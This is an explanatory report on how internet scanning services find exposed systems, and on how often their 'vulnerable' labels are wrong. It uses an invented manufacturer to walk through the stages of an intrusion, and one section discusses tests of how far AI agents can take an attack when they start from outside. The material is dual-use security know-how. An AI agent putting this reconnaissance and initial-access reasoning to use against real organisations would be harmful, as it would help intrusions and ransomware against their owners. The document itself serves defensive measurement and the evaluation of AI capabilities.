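# Internet-facing exposure measured by scanning services, and what it means for AI agents seeking initial access

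## What is an organisation's external attack surface?

An organisation's external attack surface is everything belonging to it that a stranger can reach from the internet. It includes websites, mail servers, the gateways through which staff log in from home, and anything that someone connected and forgot to disconnect. The broader term *attack surface*, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it, covers every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. That includes a USB socket in a reception area, which is not part of the external attack surface because nobody can reach it from the internet. Anyone online can reach the external part, so outsiders can also measure it. Scanning services continually probe the internet and publish or sell an index of the systems that respond.

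### An invented company

Fennick Castings, an invented manufacturer with 200 employees, has four machines that accept connections from anyone on the internet. The first runs the website, which has a catalogue and an order form. The second is a VPN gateway that staff use to reach the office network from home. It is an edge appliance, meaning a device at the network boundary. The third is a Windows computer in the accounts department. Last spring the IT manager opened remote desktop access to it from the whole internet so that a contractor could work on it remotely. The contractor finished in six weeks, but the access is still open. The fourth is a test server that nobody now at Fennick knows exists. A former employee set it up three years ago, on a machine rented from a hosting company, to try out a web shop.

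The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials of commercial monitoring products with 27 organisations. One of them discovered that several old websites it thought it had shut down were still running (*Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, 2025).

Each of Fennick's machines has an IP address, the number by which other computers find it, such as 203.0.113.10. IPv4, the older form of address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. One address can host many programs, so each program listens on its own port, numbered from 0 to 65,535. By convention, encrypted web pages use port 443. The Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which lets a user operate a Windows computer over a network, normally uses port 3389, but either service can be set to use a different port.

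An exposed service is a program that answers connections from the public internet at a given address and port. An open port is not proof of a service, because many firewalls and honeypots (decoy systems that attract and record attacks) accept connections on ports where no service runs. *Port vs Service*, a chapter of the Shodan scanning service's handbook, gives the example of Modbus, a protocol for industrial equipment. A scan finds more than a million open Modbus ports, but "only a handful" run the service. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the rival scanning service of that name, reports about 42,000 confirmed Modbus services in August 2024. Counting open ports would therefore have overstated the number of services by a factor of twenty or more.

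When a service answers, it often returns text or data about itself, known as its banner. Shodan's *Data Types* includes an example from a web server whose banner contains the software's name and version, nginx 1.1.19. Another example, from a Siemens industrial controller, contains the firmware version, the serial number and the label "S7_Turbine", which suggests what the machine is for. Fennick's test server returns a banner with the version of its web software, which is three years old, and anyone who reads the banner can look up the known flaws in that version.

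The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a public catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. Each record's identifier is called a CVE. For example, CVE-2019-0708, nicknamed BlueKeep, is a flaw in Windows remote desktop that lets an attacker run programs on an unpatched computer without logging in.

The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and late July 2026, close to the total for all of 2025, itself a record year, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The research group Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before April. In April, Anthropic announced a model able to find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun using such models to harden critical software. Most of the newly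 recorded flaws will never matter to Fennick because it does not run the affected software or does not expose it to the internet. Participants in a July 2026 CVE Program forum said that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk, and that risk depends partly on exposure (CVE Program, 2026).

### Who is looking

Three scanning services supply much of the evidence on exposure. The programmer John Matherly launched one of them, Shodan, in 2009. Shodan calls itself a search engine for internet-connected devices. Its customers use it to monitor their own equipment, judge how exposed their suppliers are, or see how many machines a new vulnerability could affect.

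Censys began in 2015 as a University of Michigan research project and became a company in 2018. Its data goes to security teams, governments and insurers setting premiums. Durumeric and colleagues counted 509 research papers and theses that use it.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, sends network owners free daily reports about problems on their own addresses. In a July 2026 summary, Shadowserver (2026) said it supports over 10,000 organisations, including 201 national response teams, the government-backed groups that coordinate a country's handling of security incidents. Each day Shadowserver scans 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses on 148 ports, and 381 million hosts respond.

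Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have used Shodan and Censys to find vulnerable systems, and that some have posed as researchers to get access. Censys now gives some applicants delayed data, or data without CVE labels.

Fennick's managers might object that they never agreed to a scan, a reaction NCSC met repeatedly in its trials. Several organisations wanted formal approval before they let a monitoring product probe them, although other parties were very likely probing them already. The Censys team estimates that its scanners alone probe each public address about once every two and a half minutes.

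### Reachable, affected, exploitable, broken into

Suppose a flaw is discovered in Fennick's model of VPN gateway, and a scanning service reports that 40,000 of these gateways are online. Headlines may report this as 40,000 vulnerable companies, or 40,000 hacked ones, although each of these three claims needs different evidence.

A system is reachable if it answers when a stranger connects to it. Some counts measure only this. Shadowserver's *INFO: Device Identification Report* (2021), for example, lists routers, firewalls and other devices by maker and model, without assessing whether any of them is vulnerable. A sample record in Shadowserver's *Accessible RDP Report* (2022) shows a computer in Helsinki whose remote desktop service answers on port 3389. The "N" in the columns for BlueKeep means the scan did not find that one flaw, but the record cannot show whether the password was strong.

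A system runs an affected version if its software falls within the range that a CVE record covers. Scanners usually infer this from the banner or a similar clue. One check in Shadowserver's *CRITICAL: Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021, last revised November 2026) flags any copy of the email software Zimbra built before 26 July 2022. The check uses only the build date, and Shadowserver warns that some of the results will be wrong.

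A system is exploitable as configured if an outsider could get in given how its owner has set it up. Running an affected software version doesn't prove that a system is exploitable, and a system can be exploitable without one. Shadowserver cautions in the same report that its check for several flaws in VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, looks only at the version, and that the owner may have other protections in place. Systems that are exploitable without an affected version matter at least as much. In October 2024 Censys found control screens for water systems in 268 US towns and cities that anyone could operate without logging in. An intruder needed no software flaw, so a search for affected versions could have missed them all. Durumeric and colleagues report that the Environmental Protection Agency then worked with state officials and the utilities to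 take more than 97% of the screens off the internet.

A system is compromised only if someone has broken into it. The evidence usually lies on the machine or in its traffic, for example a web shell, a small program that an intruder leaves behind to take commands over the web. A patch fixes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it, so a machine can drop out of every count of vulnerable systems while the intruder still controls it. Shadowserver therefore urges recipients of its report to search for signs of compromise as well as fix the flaw.

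Fennick's four services show how the conditions come apart:

| Service | Reachable | Affected version | Exploitable as configured | Broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | No | No | No |
| VPN gateway | Yes | Yes | No: the flawed feature is off | No |
| Remote desktop | Yes | No | Yes: the contractor's password has leaked | Not yet |
| Test server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, last winter |

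A scan that compares version numbers would flag the gateway and the test server, but only one of them correctly. It would also miss the remote desktop.

### From outside to inside

A break-in at Fennick would be the start of an intrusion and not the whole of it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods that divides an intrusion into fifteen kinds of goal. A coarser sequence of six stages is enough to follow one attack:

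1. Reconnaissance. The attacker gathers information about Fennick and finds the remote desktop. If the information comes from a scanning service's index, Fennick's own logs show no trace of the attacker.
2. Initial access. The attacker logs in with the contractor's leaked password.
3. Foothold. The attacker now has a position inside, on the accounts computer, with whatever rights the contractor had.
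4. Privilege escalation. Those rights are narrow, so the attacker looks for a way to become an administrator.
5. Lateral movement. From the accounts computer the attacker moves on to the file server and the backups.
6. Objective. The attacker steals the files, encrypts them for ransom, or does both.

The external attack surface matters most in the first two stages. It also affects the third, because the way in determines where the attacker lands. Whoever broke into the test server last winter got a rented machine with no connection to Fennick's office and may never have learned whose it was. The accounts computer is a far better place to start. After that, the layout of the internal network matters more than anything visible from outside. The exception is a stolen VPN login, which also lets the attacker back in until someone changes the password. MITRE lists remote access services under both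 initial access and persistence.

Attackers can get into an organisation without using an exposed service. Of the eleven techniques that MITRE lists under initial access, two directly involve exposed services: exploiting a weakness in an internet-facing system, and entering through a remote access service such as a VPN. A third, the use of valid accounts, often takes place at the same login pages. Most of the others bypass internet-facing systems, using a deceptive email, a compromised supplier, an infected USB stick or the office Wi-Fi. Durumeric and colleagues nonetheless call internet-facing infrastructure the primary target for initial access. Their employer sells monitoring of such infrastructure, so the claim should be checked against incident data.

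### Where tests of AI agents begin

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that plans and carries out many steps with little human direction. Many tests of how far such agents can take an intrusion begin after initial access. Researchers give the agent a foothold in a cyber range, an emulated network built for attack and defence exercises, and score what it does from there. At Fennick, the equivalent would be starting the agent on the accounts computer, already logged in.

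A real attacker starts from outside, perhaps knowing only the company's name. They have to find the four machines, connect them with Fennick, and work out that the fully patched computer with the leaked password is a better target than the gateway whose version number makes it look vulnerable. They will also spend some effort on systems that turn out to be secure or to be honeypots. A test that starts at the third stage doesn't measure any of this work.

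How much that omission matters depends partly on the agents and partly on the organisations they would face. If most organisations have at least one easy way in, as Fennick does, the missing stages take an attacker little effort, and a test that starts inside covers most of the real task. If most of the systems that scans label vulnerable would withstand an attempt, many agents might never reach the point where the tests begin. Counts of exposed systems are the natural evidence for deciding between these possibilities, as long as they measure what they appear to.

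## How do scanning services find and count exposed systems?

A scanning service sends small packets to billions of addresses, examines the responses, and keeps a record of each exposed service until it stops responding. Each scanning service chooses where to look and how long to trust an old result, and these choices can make one scanning service's published total several times another's. Censys has described its choices in the most detail, in the 2025 paper by Durumeric and colleagues.

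### From probe to record

Censys would add Fennick's accounts computer, which has remote desktop open on port 3389, to its index in two phases. In the first, it sends a packet requesting a connection to that port. The scanner keeps no list of the packets it has sent and only watches for replies, a method known as stateless scanning. This makes it fast, because most addresses never reply and the scanner doesn't wait for them. But it can't tell whether a packet was lost on the way or there is no computer at that address.

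Censys runs three sets of these discovery scans at once:

- Every day it probes all IPv4 addresses on about 200 ports. Half are the ports that respond most often, and half are the standard ports of protocols that Censys wants to track.
- At least once a day it probes known cloud networks on 300 ports, because rented machines come and go quickly.
- In the background it works through all 65,536 ports on every address, which takes about nine months.

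The daily scan would find Fennick's remote desktop within a day or so. If the IT manager had moved it to port 47,123, Censys might not have found it until the slow scan reached that port. To find such services sooner, Censys also tries to predict where they are, using several dozen statistical models trained on earlier results, with features such as network and location. If many routers from one internet provider have a login page on an unusual port, a model might lead Censys to try that port on the provider's other addresses. Prediction finds services that Censys would otherwise miss, but it also means the index over-represents predictable ones. Durumeric and colleagues suggest that researchers who need a representative sample scan a random subset of addresses and ports themselves.

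In the second phase, Censys tries to identify whatever replied. The scanner first waits for the service to send something unprompted. If nothing arrives, it tries the protocol normally assigned to that port, and then other common ones, such as a web request. Even an error can identify the service, since a mail server that receives a web request returns a mail server's error message. Censys then uses one of about 200 protocol-specific scanners to complete a full handshake, the opening exchange that a real client would carry out.

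Software compares the scan result with just over 10,000 fingerprints, patterns that indicate a manufacturer, model or software version. The title of a login page alone, for instance, can identify the device behind it. Censys also attaches CVEs at this stage, so any error in the version carries over into the vulnerability label.

Censys repeats the second phase at least daily for every service in the index. If a service does not answer one of the three scanning sites (Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong), Censys tries from the others over the next 24 hours. It marks the service as pending removal after the first failure and deletes it if it still has not answered after 72 hours. This delay keeps services from vanishing and reappearing with every brief outage, which could open a new repair ticket at a customer each time. A longer delay would leave dead services in the count and make security teams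 seem slower at fixing problems than they are.

When a new CVE appears, Censys scans the relevant ports more often for several weeks. A count of the affected product could therefore rise partly because of the extra scanning.

### The arithmetic of a full scan

Durumeric and colleagues report that Censys sends 26.5 million discovery probes a second, using 17 gigabits a second of bandwidth. That is about 80 bytes per probe, roughly the size of a connection request with its addressing and no content.

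The background scan gets 8 of the 17 gigabits, enough for about 12.5 million probes a second. Shadowserver's figure of 3.7 billion scannable IPv4 addresses then gives the length of a full pass:

3.7 billion addresses × 65,536 ports ÷ 12.5 million probes a second ≈ 19.4 million seconds ≈ 225 days

This is about seven and a half months, reasonably close to the nine months that Censys reports. Slightly larger packets or some interruptions would explain the difference.

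Durumeric and colleagues also write that the background scan covers every address on 100 random ports a day, but this figure is probably an error or describes only part of the scan. At that pace, covering all 65,536 ports would take 655 days, or nearly 22 months. Finishing in nine months requires about 240 ports a day, and 8 gigabits a second would allow about 290. GreyNoise (2024), a company that records scanning traffic, put 24 new sensors online and found that Censys probed 36,056 different ports on them in a week. If Censys picks ports at random for each address, and each sensor has one address, 100 ports a day would have produced about 15,000 different ports and 290 a day about 34,000, so this measurement also points to the faster pace.

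No service checks every port on every address daily, because that would take 2.8 billion probes a second, more than 100 times Censys's current total. Each address would receive 65,536 probes a day from Censys instead of about 600. Networks already block aggressive scanners, so beyond some point a service that sends more probes finds fewer systems.

### Websites that respond only to a name

Many websites can share one IP address. When a browser connects, it sends the name of the requested site, and the server uses that name to choose which site to return. A scanner that has only the address may get a default page or an error, even if hundreds of sites are running there. Most web services are reachable only by name, according to Durumeric and colleagues.

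Censys therefore scans websites separately, using a list of names. It collects the names from redirects, commercial records of name lookups, and certificate transparency logs, which are public registers of the certificates that websites use for encryption. If Fennick's former employee obtained a certificate for the test shop, anyone can read the shop's name in those logs. Censys refreshes its data on these sites at least monthly, not daily, so that data can be much older than its data on remote desktops. Its headline total of 794 million services excludes these sites, although attackers target them. Durumeric and colleagues cite the ransomware group CL0P's attacks on sites running the file-transfer software MOVEit.

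### How much each engine sees

The size of an index is an unreliable measure of how many live services it covers, because some entries will be out of date or duplicates. Durumeric and colleagues compared five engines: Censys, Shodan, the Chinese engines Fofa and ZoomEye, and the Armenian engine Netlas. They looked up 10,000 random IP addresses in all five, then contacted every service listed to see whether it still responded. They used the results to estimate how many of each engine's entries were live and distinct. They also pooled the live services found by the five engines and calculated the share that each engine listed.

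| Engine | Services listed | Live and distinct (estimate) | Share found, top 10 ports | Share found, next 90 ports | Share found, other ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 730 million | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| Shodan | 810 million | 550 million | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 403 million | 63% | 62% | 43% |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 346 million | 82% | 54% | 26% |
| Netlas | 877 million | 270 million | 63% | 27% | 3% |

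ZoomEye lists more than four times as many services as Censys but fewer than half as many live ones. Only 10% of ZoomEye's entries responded, and some were more than three years old. More than a third of the entries at Fofa and Netlas were duplicates.

These percentages leave out services that all five engines missed. To estimate how many there are, the team scanned a random 0.1% of all address and port combinations for a week in August 2024 and found 4.1 million services. That scales up to 4.1 billion across the whole internet, but many of these appear to be false. About 0.2% of the hosts answered on more than 20 ports with nearly identical false services, which outnumber real ones in a scan of all ports. After removing those hosts, the team estimated that Censys finds 98% of services on the ten busiest ports, 97% on the busiest 100, and 62% across all ports. If its 730 million live services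 are 62% of the total, the total is about 1.2 billion, and Censys, the most complete of the five indexes, lacks about 450 million of them.

A count of services is also much larger than a count of machines. *Expanding Access, Exposing Risk* (2026), a study of customers of the satellite internet provider Starlink, used April 2025 Censys data containing about 230 million hosts outside Starlink's network. That is between three and four services per host. The host count also suggests that only about 600 of the 10,000 random addresses in the comparison had any service. The team reports that 50 services are enough to estimate what share of an engine's entries is live, but small differences between engines on the less popular ports deserve less confidence.

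Some errors come from wrong labels rather than old data. Shodan listed 216,000 services as running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers, but only about 2,600 were genuine. It had applied the label to anything on a particular port whose response contained two common words. Censys, which requires a completed handshake, listed 2,700, of which 2,500 were genuine, slightly fewer than Shodan found.

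All seven authors work for Censys, and they used their own handshake software to decide which services were live. This could have understated the accuracy of an engine that implements a protocol differently, but the team checked some results with another tool and found no sign of this. The engines' own timestamps also support the main finding, since the older an engine's data was, the less accurate it was. The size of Censys's lead is less certain than the staleness of its rivals' data.

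### How soon a new service appears

The Censys team also timed how quickly the engines find new systems. In September 2024 it put 100 honeypots on Google's cloud and waited for connections from Censys and Shodan, the two engines whose scanners it could clearly identify. The median time to discovery was 5.7 hours for Censys and 60.9 hours for Shodan. For remote desktop on its usual port, the medians were 5.7 and 78.5 hours. Censys took 66 hours to find a web server on port 500, and Shodan did not find it. Testing on a cloud network favours Censys, which runs extra daily scans of cloud networks. A computer in an office like Fennick's could go undetected for longer.

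GreyNoise measured much faster first contact. All but two of the scanning services that reached its sensors contacted at least one within five minutes of that sensor coming online. The two results are compatible because GreyNoise timed each service's first packet to any port on whichever of the 24 sensors it reached fastest, while the Censys team timed arrival at particular open ports.

A scanning service's index can be out of date even for servers it contacts. Bennett, Abdou and van Oorschot (2021), in *Empirical Scanning Analysis of Censys and Shodan*, rented five servers in the spring of 2020 and posted a new random text on each server's web page every day for 47 days. Of the 235 texts, Censys captured 25 and Shodan 19. The captured texts were searchable within 24 hours of going online. Censys retrieved each server's page about once every five days, compared with the daily refresh it now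 reports.

### What outside comparisons find

Independent researchers agree that the engines differ, but they do not always rank Censys first. In *Measuring Discrepancies in Attack Surfaces Generated by Internet Intelligence Platforms*, Price, Austin and colleagues (2025) mapped attack surfaces with Shodan, Censys and ZoomEye and found that the results differed in size and in how they changed over time. The causes are hard for outsiders to establish. In slides on the study, Price (2025) lists Shodan's scanning method as proprietary and puts question marks beside ZoomEye's.

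The DeadBolt ransomware encrypted network storage devices and replaced their login pages with a ransom note that scanners could read. In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) collected the infections that Shodan and Censys recorded between December 2022 and March 2023. Of 11,282 infected IP addresses, 43.1% appeared in both engines' data, 45.5% only in Shodan's and 11.4% only in Censys's.

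This is hard to reconcile with the Censys team's estimate that its index contains 96% of Shodan's live services. Part of the explanation is that the team compared services that were live at one moment in 2024, while Gomez and colleagues pooled results over three months, during which many devices changed IP address. The ransom notes allow a correction, because DeadBolt seems to have given each victim a separate Bitcoin payment address, which stayed the same when the device's IP address changed. The 11,282 IP addresses correspond to 4,997 payment addresses, so counting IP addresses would have more than doubled the number of victims. Counted by payment address, 79.2% of victims appeared in both engines, 19.7% only in Shodan and 1.1% only in Censys, so Shodan still had better coverage.

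Most of the victims who paid were in neither data set. Gomez and colleagues reconstructed nearly all of the ransom payments from the public record of Bitcoin transactions, and the two engines' data led to only 2.6% of them. Timing explains much of the gap. DeadBolt had been active since January 2022, almost a year before the collection began, and a device no longer shows a ransom note once its owner has cleaned or unplugged it.

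### How deeply each service probes

Shodan works differently from Censys. Shodan's *Trends in Internet Exposure* (2020) describes crawlers that run around the clock without sweeping through ranges of addresses. They choose addresses at random, according to *A Continent-Wide Assessment of Cyber Vulnerability Across Africa* (2023), which cites Shodan's founder. The crawlers attempt a full handshake and collect more for some protocols. With remote desktop, for example, they take a screenshot of the login screen and extract its text. The CODESYS labels suggest that Shodan has been less careful with some protocols. Its trend charts count every distinct address seen during a month, so a device that changes address each week can be counted four times.

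Shadowserver, which sends its reports to network owners, checked for far more weaknesses than the other scanners GreyNoise observed. Shadowserver's 2026 description of its daily scans lists 148 ports, but GreyNoise saw it probe 19,166 in a week, so the daily scans may be only part of its work. A Shadowserver count usually covers a narrower set of systems than a Censys count but includes more information about what is wrong with them.

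*Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the engines probe a service after finding it. The researchers ran 28 honeypots in Tokyo, Singapore, Beijing and Shenzhen for a year and identified visits from Censys, Shodan, Fofa and ZoomEye. For each of twelve common services, they defined a minimal probe, just enough to confirm what the service was, and treated anything beyond it as unauthorised access. All four engines exceeded the minimal probe. Shodan did so for almost every service, and on imitation security cameras it tried 25 sensitive addresses that on a real camera could return settings or live pictures. Censys did so for six services, although it told the researchers that it never logs in or reads databases.

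Durumeric and colleagues reply that a scanner that recorded only the presence of a service could not establish what was exposed or who owned it, and so could not help anyone fix it. Deeper probes do produce better evidence. For example, Shodan's request to Redis databases succeeded without a password on 59,725 of the 79,664 it listed, which is direct evidence that a stranger can get into those databases. But in making such a request, the scanner itself obtains information without the owner's permission.

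Wu and colleagues also compared the ports that the engines probed most often with those probed by all other visitors to the honeypots. All four engines probed port 443, used for encrypted websites, most often. The standard remote desktop port ranked second among the other visitors, sixth for Shodan and outside the top ten for Censys.

### What scans miss

The largest known gap in coverage is on non-standard ports. Fewer than 3% of unencrypted web services use port 80, their standard port, according to research that Durumeric and colleagues cite. Moving a service to a non-standard port is still a poor way to hide it. Wu and colleagues found that the engines also look for remote desktop on the ports on either side of the usual one.

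Blocking and network faults hide other systems. Earlier research cited by Bennett and colleagues found that a scan from a single location misses 4% of web services and 16% of services for SSH, a protocol for remote logins. Scanning from three locations, as Censys now does, reduces the loss for web services to 1%. Formal opt-outs have little effect, since the 39 organisations that Censys excludes hold only 0.03% of the address space. An organisation can also block a scanner's known addresses, and Wu and colleagues found 665 of the engines' addresses on a public blocklist. Fofa replaces its addresses about every three months, which makes it harder to block. If an organisation blocks Censys, its systems drop out of Censys's count, but an attacker can still reach them from other addresses.

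When devices change addresses often, scanners can miss them or count them twice. A device is missed if its address changes before the scanner returns, and can be counted twice if its address changes between scans. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026), researchers searching for exposed medical systems kept the delay between discovering a service and confirming it as short as possible for this reason.

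A scanner can also contact a device and still fail to record it. *Transparent Forwarders* (Nawrocki, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examines devices that pass on DNS queries, the requests that turn website names into IP addresses. When a scanner queries some of these devices, the answer comes back from a different address. Shadowserver, Censys and Shodan probed the researchers' test devices of this kind, but none identified them, apparently because the services did not match answers to queries. The researchers found more than half a million such devices, about a quarter of all openly accessible DNS systems.

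IPv6, the newer form of address, has too many addresses to scan exhaustively. A single standard IPv6 subnet has 18 billion billion, and at 26.5 million probes a second, Censys would need about 22,000 years to try one port on each. It therefore scans only the IPv6 addresses it learns of in other ways, mainly by looking up known domain names. Durumeric and colleagues consider the gap tolerable because most services with an IPv6 address also have an IPv4 one, and because an attacker would be unlikely to find the rest. The second reason looks weaker than it did. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) examines scanners that collect IPv6 addresses from computers that contact public time servers, and cites reports that Shodan has done this. In *How Did You Find That Address?*, Kappes, Steger and colleagues (2026) found various scanners that locate IPv6 targets through domain names, each with its own sources.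 An attacker who knows a company's domain name can start the same way.

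## How reliable is the label "vulnerable" in scan data?

A scanning service can use two methods to decide whether to label Fennick's VPN gateway vulnerable. Banner-based detection reads the software's version from the banner and looks up the CVEs recorded for that version. Payload-based detection sends a harmless request designed to trigger a response that reveals the flaw. Because the flawed feature is turned off on Fennick's gateway, a banner-based check would wrongly label it vulnerable, but a payload-based check probably would not.

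Banner-based detection takes much less effort because a single banner is enough to look up every known flaw in a product, whereas payload-based detection needs a separate test for each CVE. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen et al., 2025) found that Shodan tracked 8,237 CVEs in 2024 and had payload-based tests for only 38 of them. Shodan marks a label "verified" if a test supports it and "unverified" if it only inferred the flaw. It warns that unverified labels can include many false positives, and it alerts monitoring customers only about verified ones. Shadowserver says that most of the assessments in its report on Microsoft Exchange mail servers are based on the software version.

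### How banner-based detection fails

Some services reveal no version. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) lists several causes, including owners who suppress banners and intermediary machines that answer in a server's place. Hidden versions lower the count of vulnerable devices. Censys (2024) warned that its count of vulnerable Ivanti VPN gateways could be too low because not all of them advertise a version. Occasionally, a missing version is informative. Citrix removed a version identifier from recent releases of its NetScaler appliances, so Shadowserver treats devices that still show one as unpatched.

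Backporting, by contrast, makes counts too high. A supplier that backports takes the fix from a new version of a program and applies it to an older version that its customers still use. Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* gives the example of PHP 5.3, a version of a web programming language. PHP's developers stopped supporting it in August 2014, and a serious flaw became public that October. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, added the fix to its own copy. A patched server still reports version 5.3, so a scanner that checks only the version number labels the server vulnerable.

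Backporting made it harder to count the servers vulnerable to regreSSHion, a flaw in the remote login software OpenSSH that became public in July 2024. TechTarget reported that the security company Qualys had found more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers by searching Censys and Shodan. Unit 42 (2024), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 7.3 million servers with affected versions, but said this was probably still an overcount because it could not reliably account for backported fixes. Censys' *July 2, 2024 Advisory* (2024) partly corrected for them by leaving out of its search certain Ubuntu, Debian and FreeBSD builds whose banners identify the patched package.

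Product names cause errors too. To look up CVEs, a scanner translates the banner into a standardised product name and searches for CVE records that list that name. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 207 CVEs in Siemens industrial equipment. In 15% of them, the description mentioned affected devices that were missing from the record's list of standardised names. A scanner that relied on the list would have missed those devices.

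As with Fennick's gateway, a correct version number can still mislead because of how a system is set up. Shadowserver checks VMware's vCenter management software for several flaws by reading the version from its web interface, but to exploit them an attacker needs to reach a different service on the same machine. Shadowserver therefore adds a second tag if that service is also exposed. For a 2024 flaw in Palo Alto firewalls, it tags unpatched devices only as "possible", because it cannot see whether the owner has applied a workaround. For a CVE involving a door-entry system's default password, Shadowserver checks the version and does not try to log in, so it may flag a building whose manager has changed the password.

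### How payload-based detection fails

A payload-based test can miss a real flaw if a firewall blocks the request or the owner has moved the page it looks for. It can also flag a safe system as vulnerable. In January 2024 Shadowserver began testing Ivanti VPN gateways for two flaws by checking whether they showed the blocking message that Ivanti's temporary fix produces. It had to add translations of the message, because protected gateways set to other languages would otherwise have looked vulnerable. In February it changed the test again, because owners who installed the permanent patch could remove the temporary fix, which also removed the message.

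### Checking the labels independently

Huang and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, compared the labels of Shodan and two other scanning services, ONYPHE and LeakIX, with their own payload-based scans. They ran these scans with Nuclei, an open-source scanner whose tests, called templates, come mostly from volunteers. They chose 37 CVEs that both Shodan and Nuclei covered. Shodan had payload-based tests for 17 of these and relied on banners for the other 20.

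The team first tested templates on deliberately vulnerable software in containers, which are isolated copies of a program with a known set-up. Six of the first 25 templates failed to detect the flaw, and the team repaired four of them. In the end, it had working templates for all 20 banner-based CVEs, but could validate only three of the 17 templates for payload-based CVEs. Much of the remaining software, such as Microsoft Exchange, is very hard to run in a container.

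The team then collected 104,930 endpoints (pairs of an address and a port) that Shodan had flagged for at least one of the 37 CVEs in the first three weeks of July 2024. It took at most 15,000 per CVE because Shodan listed 956,543 for one Apache web server flaw. Between 28 July and 17 August, it ran every template against every endpoint five times. About 27% of the endpoints did not respond in a typical round. After the team removed failed scans and endpoints whose results changed between rounds, 81,681 endpoints remained.

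The scans contradicted most of Shodan's banner-based labels. For 18 of 21 CVEs, more than 95% of the endpoints Shodan had flagged showed no flaw when scanned with Nuclei. The 21 include two CVEs for which Shodan uses both methods. Overall, the team judged about 95% of the banner-based detections to be false.

Shodan's payload-based labels were much more reliable, but they missed many systems. For 11 of the 17 CVEs, Nuclei confirmed more than 90% of Shodan's detections. For 10 of the 17, it found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable endpoints as Shodan, and across all 17 it made 13,275 more detections.

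Results for individual CVEs varied widely:

| Software | Nuclei compared with Shodan's payload-based labels |
|---|---|
| Metabase (data analysis) | Confirmed Shodan's detections and found about ten times as many |
| Grafana (dashboards) | Agreed on most endpoints |
| Bitbucket (code hosting) | Contradicted almost all of Shodan's detections |
| PaperCut (print management) | Found none, against Shodan's 51 |

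The Bitbucket template needs access to a public code repository, and owners can block this access without installing the patch. The team concluded that its PaperCut template was probably faulty, because ONYPHE had also found three vulnerable endpoints.

The comparison with ONYPHE gave a similar pattern. For eight of ten CVEs, Nuclei contradicted fewer than 5% of ONYPHE's detections and made 1.1 to 104 times as many detections itself. For eight of the ten, Shodan's and ONYPHE's results also differed more often than they matched. Some of these differences reflect ONYPHE's choice of ports, since all the endpoints came from Shodan. LeakIX, which focuses on security problems other than CVEs, made only 102 detections on 46 endpoints, too few to judge its accuracy.

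The 95% figure may be too high. Five of the templates for banner-based CVEs found nothing on any endpoint, contradicting all of Shodan's labels for those flaws. All five had worked in a container, but a container reproduces only one set-up, and a template that works there can miss the same flaw on a server that is set up differently.

Huang and colleagues also found that, for the two CVEs that Shodan detects by both methods, no endpoint had both a verified and an unverified label. They take this as evidence that Shodan's own tests contradict its banner-based labels, but the overlap would be close to zero even if the banners were usually right. Shodan's documentation shows that each service's record lists a CVE only once, as either verified or unverified, and that a successful test changes the label from unverified to verified.

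### A test with known answers

Nobody knows which of the 104,930 endpoints were vulnerable, so the team also ran 43 containers for a week, 19 vulnerable and 24 safe, covering ten CVEs. It scanned them with Nuclei and put identical copies online for the scanning services to find. It then measured each scanner's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of vulnerable systems it detects).

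| | Nuclei | Shodan | ONYPHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs assessed | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Vulnerable systems detected | 15 of 19 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Safe systems wrongly flagged | 0 of 24 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 5 |
| Precision | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Recall | 79% | 75% | 100% |

These percentages rest on very few systems. ONYPHE's 80% comes from one error in five detections. Nuclei's four misses all came from two templates the team already knew were faulty, and Nuclei found every vulnerable system for the other eight CVEs. Shodan produced no result for nine containers, which the table leaves out. Three of them were vulnerable, and counting those as misses lowers Shodan's recall to 63%.

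The choice of containers probably explains much of the difference between Shodan's 86% precision and the finding that 95% of its banner-based labels are false. All three wrongly flagged containers reported an affected version but were safe because of a patch, a workaround or their default settings. Only four of the 24 safe containers fit this description. Most of the others ran versions without the flaw, which are easy to classify. On the internet, safe servers that report an affected version may far outnumber vulnerable ones.

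One of Shodan's two false labels was for a flaw that it lists as verified, possibly because Shodan sent few kinds of requests. On port 8080, which web software often uses, the team recorded 8 different requests from Shodan, 11 from ONYPHE and 1,774 from Nuclei. The team saw no requests from Shodan or ONYPHE that clearly targeted a particular CVE, so a "verified" label may sometimes rest on less evidence than the word implies.

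### What 10,000 vulnerable hosts could mean

Suppose a headline reports 10,000 vulnerable hosts. If the labels are banner-based and 95% are false, only 500 are vulnerable. If they are payload-based and 10% are false, 9,000 are vulnerable, and the scan has probably missed others. For ten of the 17 CVEs, the Delft team found at least twice as many vulnerable endpoints as Shodan. At that ratio, the total would be 20,000 or more.

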